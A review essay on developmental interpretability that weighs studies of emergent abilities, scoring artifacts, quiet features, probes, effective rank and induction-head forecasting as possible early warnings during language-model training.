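Developers of large language models want to know about new abilities, especially dangerous ones, before they appear. Testing a finished model shows only what it has already learned. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) argues that signs visible during training would let developers intervene before an unsafe ability forms.

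The worry comes partly from reports of abilities that appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a warning during training concerns a single model over time. In both cases, a jump might come from how researchers score the answers.

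### Jumps that come from scoring

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *L* tokens are right is then $p^L$. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use this formula to show how steady progress can look sudden. For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
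|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

The number of wrong tokens falls evenly, while the success rate rises about thirtyfold. A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a success rate of 1.2% has about a 30% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, and would then seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that when GPT-3 models did arithmetic, the share of correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of edits needed to correct the same answers fell smoothly. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, which both mark answers only as right or wrong.

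The choice of scoring method doesn't explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes two multiple-choice exams on which models started to improve only once their training loss fell below a certain level. The same was true when the researchers scored the probability of the right option instead of accuracy. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested single-token answers, so errors could not compound across tokens. The probability of the right token still jumped between consecutive checkpoints.

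Probabilities can also hide early progress, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is almost invisible on an ordinary plot. But Howe reports a jump even on a logarithmic scale. In Pythia models, the advantage in predicting a random sequence the second time it appears rose from 0.02 to 9.7 natural-log units between consecutive measured checkpoints. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that some jumps are real, but that which of them reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms is still an open question.

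### Attention to syntax before grammatical ability

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of such a change in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. The researchers looked for attention heads that focus on grammatically related words. To predict the word "nests", for example, one head might attend to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds". They measured how well the attention patterns alone predicted the grammatical links in a sentence, and tested whether BERT preferred acceptable sentences to similar unacceptable ones.

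The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, the attention score rose sharply and then levelled off. Grammatical ability improved abruptly later in the same drop. The order was the same in all three training runs, and the jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether the attention patterns matter by penalizing BERT for attending to grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, BERT did not learn complex grammar. This is better evidence that the patterns matter than timing alone, although the penalty also deprives the model of the words most useful for its predictions. Rewarding syntactic attention helped early in training but hurt later, and the strength of this attention did not correlate with ability across models trained from different seeds.

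The study shows the order of events but doesn't test whether earlier events can warn of later ones. The researchers located each jump by finding the sharpest upward bend in the whole curve, which requires knowing what happens afterwards.

Baherwani and colleagues later studied the link between attention and ability in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence and working out who receives an object in a story. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds, and some small models never learned them.

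The researchers then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network was nearly ready and attention was the bottleneck. However, the patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, typically 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have detected this cause in advance.

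### Quiet features

A network can also learn parts of a solution while its loss barely changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary arithmetic and finding paths through graphs. As they increased training compute, the loss in six tasks stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped quickly. Similar drops occurred within single training runs.

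Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to look for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would calculate, such as the carry in addition. Some of these, which the researchers call quiet features, were detectable before the loss dropped. Others, which they call loud features, appeared during or after the drop.

Binary addition shows why a useful feature may not reduce the loss by itself. Each digit of the answer depends on three bits, the two input digits and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that has computed only the carry still has a 50% chance of getting the digit right. The carry reduces the loss only when the network can combine it with both input digits.

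To delete a feature, the researchers moved the activation vector *x* just far enough that the probe could no longer tell whether the feature was present:

$$x^* = x - \frac{w^{\top}x + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

where *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and bias. In 16-bit addition, deleting the carry raised the loss from almost zero to 0.031, while deleting a random direction had hardly any effect. In a graph search, deleting the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.128, compared with 0.005 for a random direction. Deleting one of the input digits made no difference in 16-bit addition but a large one in 32-bit addition.

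The low loss before deletion shows that these networks had already learned the tasks. The test therefore shows that the features matter to the finished solution, but it doesn't show that their appearance predicts that a network will reach one. Testing that would also require checking for runs in which the features form but the loss never drops, as in the networks trained on wrong labels, which develop useful waves but never grok.

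Many quiet features became harder to detect again after the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks switched to other representations, though they did not investigate this. If a network had copied a feature into more directions, a linear probe should still have detected it, so replacement seems more likely than redistribution.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that the hidden features of a network with one hidden layer and specially chosen initial weights can improve while the loss stays nearly flat.

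### Information that the outputs do not yet express

The output layer can also hide what a language model has learned. *Learning to Read Out* compares the outputs of Pythia-6.9B with linear probes on its last hidden state. By step 512, a probe could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model still chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" at chance level.

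The model prefers "are" if

$$h\cdot(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) > 0,$$

where *h* is the hidden state and each *w* is a word's row in the output matrix. Suppose that *h* is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones, and that the difference between the rows is (0, 1). The result is zero in both cases, so the model can't use the information, although a probe can. If training turns the difference to (0.6, 0.8), the results become 0.6 and −0.6, and the model gets both right.

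The researchers also applied output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints to the hidden states from step 512, and even the best one performed at chance. The hidden states therefore had to change too, so a slow output layer is not the whole explanation. The output layer did lag behind the hidden states in predicting text in general. On hidden states from step 256 of Pythia-1B, the output matrix from step 1,000 gave a loss 1.5 natural-log units lower than the model's own matrix from step 256.

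To test what controls the delay, the researchers trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The outputs caught up with the probe by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but took until step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The final losses were almost the same, so a probe's lead time can depend on a training setting that has little effect on the model's final performance. However, each setting was run only once.

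This delay occurs mostly at the very start of training. Step 512 is less than 0.4% of the way through Pythia's pretraining, so these results don't show that a probe could give warning of an ability that appears much later.

### Does falling effective rank give a warning?

Measuring effective rank requires only a set of example inputs, without the labels that probes need for the information they look for. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tested effective rank in transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting lists, comparing numbers, parity, addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Every task had three levels of difficulty.

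Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. This happened in 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and network size. Addition, multiplication and remainders usually took longest, and Billa classed them as hard.

For each task, Billa measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations on 200 examples. It fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered. In every hard case in the main analysis, it reached its lowest point before the network learned the task. In an appendix that covers more difficulty levels, this happened in 89% of cases for two of the larger networks, probably because they learned single-digit multiplication while the effective rank was still falling.

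These rates are weak evidence that effective rank can give a warning. Effective rank fell at about the same time for every task, regardless of when the network later learned it. The 100% figure comes from the middle difficulty level, where no network learned a hard task before step 2,600, so an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would have done just as well. Among hard tasks, early effective rank also didn't predict which the network would learn first.

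The result also depends on the scoring. The table shows how often effective rank reached its lowest point before the model learned a hard task, counting the task as learned either when accuracy reaches 50% or when the log-probability of the right answer is halfway to its final value.

| Network size | 50% accuracy | Halfway in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 89% |
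| 7.4 million | 100% | 33% |
| 25.2 million | 89% | 33% |
| 85 million | 89% | 22% |

Billa prefers accuracy because the networks still get at most 15% of answers right at the halfway point. Accuracy is reasonable for dating when an ability becomes usable, but in larger networks, measurable progress usually began before the supposed warning.

The local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set, gave no distinct advance signal. Billa measured the coefficient only in the smallest network, where it peaked around step 400 and then declined continuously.

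Layers near the output collapsed most. In the 25-million-parameter network, effective rank on remainders fell to 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. All 32 combinations of task and network size that Billa checked showed this pattern. These figures show how far each layer fell but not which fell first, so they don't establish Billa's description of the collapse as moving from the top down. After the network learned the task, the middle layers recovered but the last layer stayed compressed.

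Probes on the last layer could often predict the right output before the network produced it, but comparing their scores directly exaggerates the difference. Just before the smallest network learned two-digit addition, it got 43% of answers right and the probe scored 75%. The network's score is the share of whole answers it got right, while the probe's is the share of single tokens, which are digits here. At 75% per digit, only about 42% of three-digit answers would be entirely right, so the probe did no better than the network. There is better evidence of hidden learning in copying five digits, where the network got no answers right but the probe's 81% per digit would correspond to about 35% of whole answers.

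Billa also tested Pythia-2.8B on a harder task, working out the order of several objects from clues. Effective rank reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then rose to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa counts this as about 49,000 steps of warning. But the same signal would have wrongly predicted the ability in Pythia-410M, where effective rank also reached its minimum at step 32 but accuracy never rose above 28% and later fell to 4%.

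### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

Howe tested one ability, induction, much more strictly. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model with this ability predicts "B". Induction needs two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head records which token came before each position, and an induction head then uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "A" and copy it. The previous-token head is therefore a natural precursor to the induction head.

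Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a model's previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Models that set off the alarm earlier also tended to learn to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before a model learned to copy, about 15% of the time it took to learn.

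The best rule based on training loss had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so a high correlation is not enough for a useful warning. The loss falls sharply when copying starts to work, so a threshold on the loss detects the change while it is happening. A previous-token head gives little benefit in this language until the second head can use it, which is probably why the loss gives so little sign of the change beforehand.

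Howe then trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these 18 runs produced a false alarm, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 19%. The test was also easier than it sounds, because a previous-token head is not useful without repetition, and the networks trained without repetition never developed one.

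To make the test harder, Howe designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without copying. The alarm went off in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by requiring a slight improvement in copying as well as the previous-token signal. In ten networks that did learn induction, the combined rule gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. However, it is no longer a purely internal signal, because it is triggered only after the ability has begun to show in the model's predictions.

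The 975-step lead also varies with training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio between the two times was steadier: across 80 runs, the networks learned to copy at about 1.19 times the alarm time. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the networks are forecast to learn copying at step 5,950. Howe set a range around this ratio before testing it at a new learning rate, and all five runs fell within that range. Nobody knows why the ratio is so stable.

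### The step to frontier models

All of these tests start with a known ability. Howe knew which attention head to watch, Naidu and colleagues knew which intermediate results an algorithm would need, and Billa had examples of every task. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Watching for a chosen list of abilities might still be useful, but it would miss any that nobody had thought of.

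Checking for false alarms is also harder at large scale. A developer usually trains a frontier model only once, so it has no matching runs in which the ability fails to appear. Howe suggests building a collection of runs designed to prevent particular abilities from forming. Even then, a change in the training method could alter the lead time, as it did in the small networks.

None of these studies tested a warning on a frontier model as it trained. The strict forecasts come from two-layer networks. Howe found that previous-token heads also form before copying in public checkpoints from three model families, but had only one run per configuration and so could not test whether the signal predicts differences between seeds. The ten-seed Pythia checkpoints that Baherwani and colleagues used would allow a rough test, though most are 1,000 steps apart, which is about how far in advance the signal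 appeared in the small networks. *Learning to Read Out* compares probes with outputs in models up to Pythia-6.9B, where the gap was visible only in hindsight.

No established warning signal comes from redistribution either. The closest case in timing is BERT, where the nonlinear dimension of the activations fell before syntactic attention formed and rose before grammar improved. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues interpret the rise as a period of rapid memorisation, which would mean the network was adding information rather than spreading it. The recovery of effective rank in Billa's networks could involve either, because the measurements don't track any particular piece of information.

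Howe's networks would be a good place to look for redistribution because we know which information to track. One could count how many heads carry information about the previous token at each training step, delete those heads one at a time, and see whether the information becomes more redundant before copying begins.
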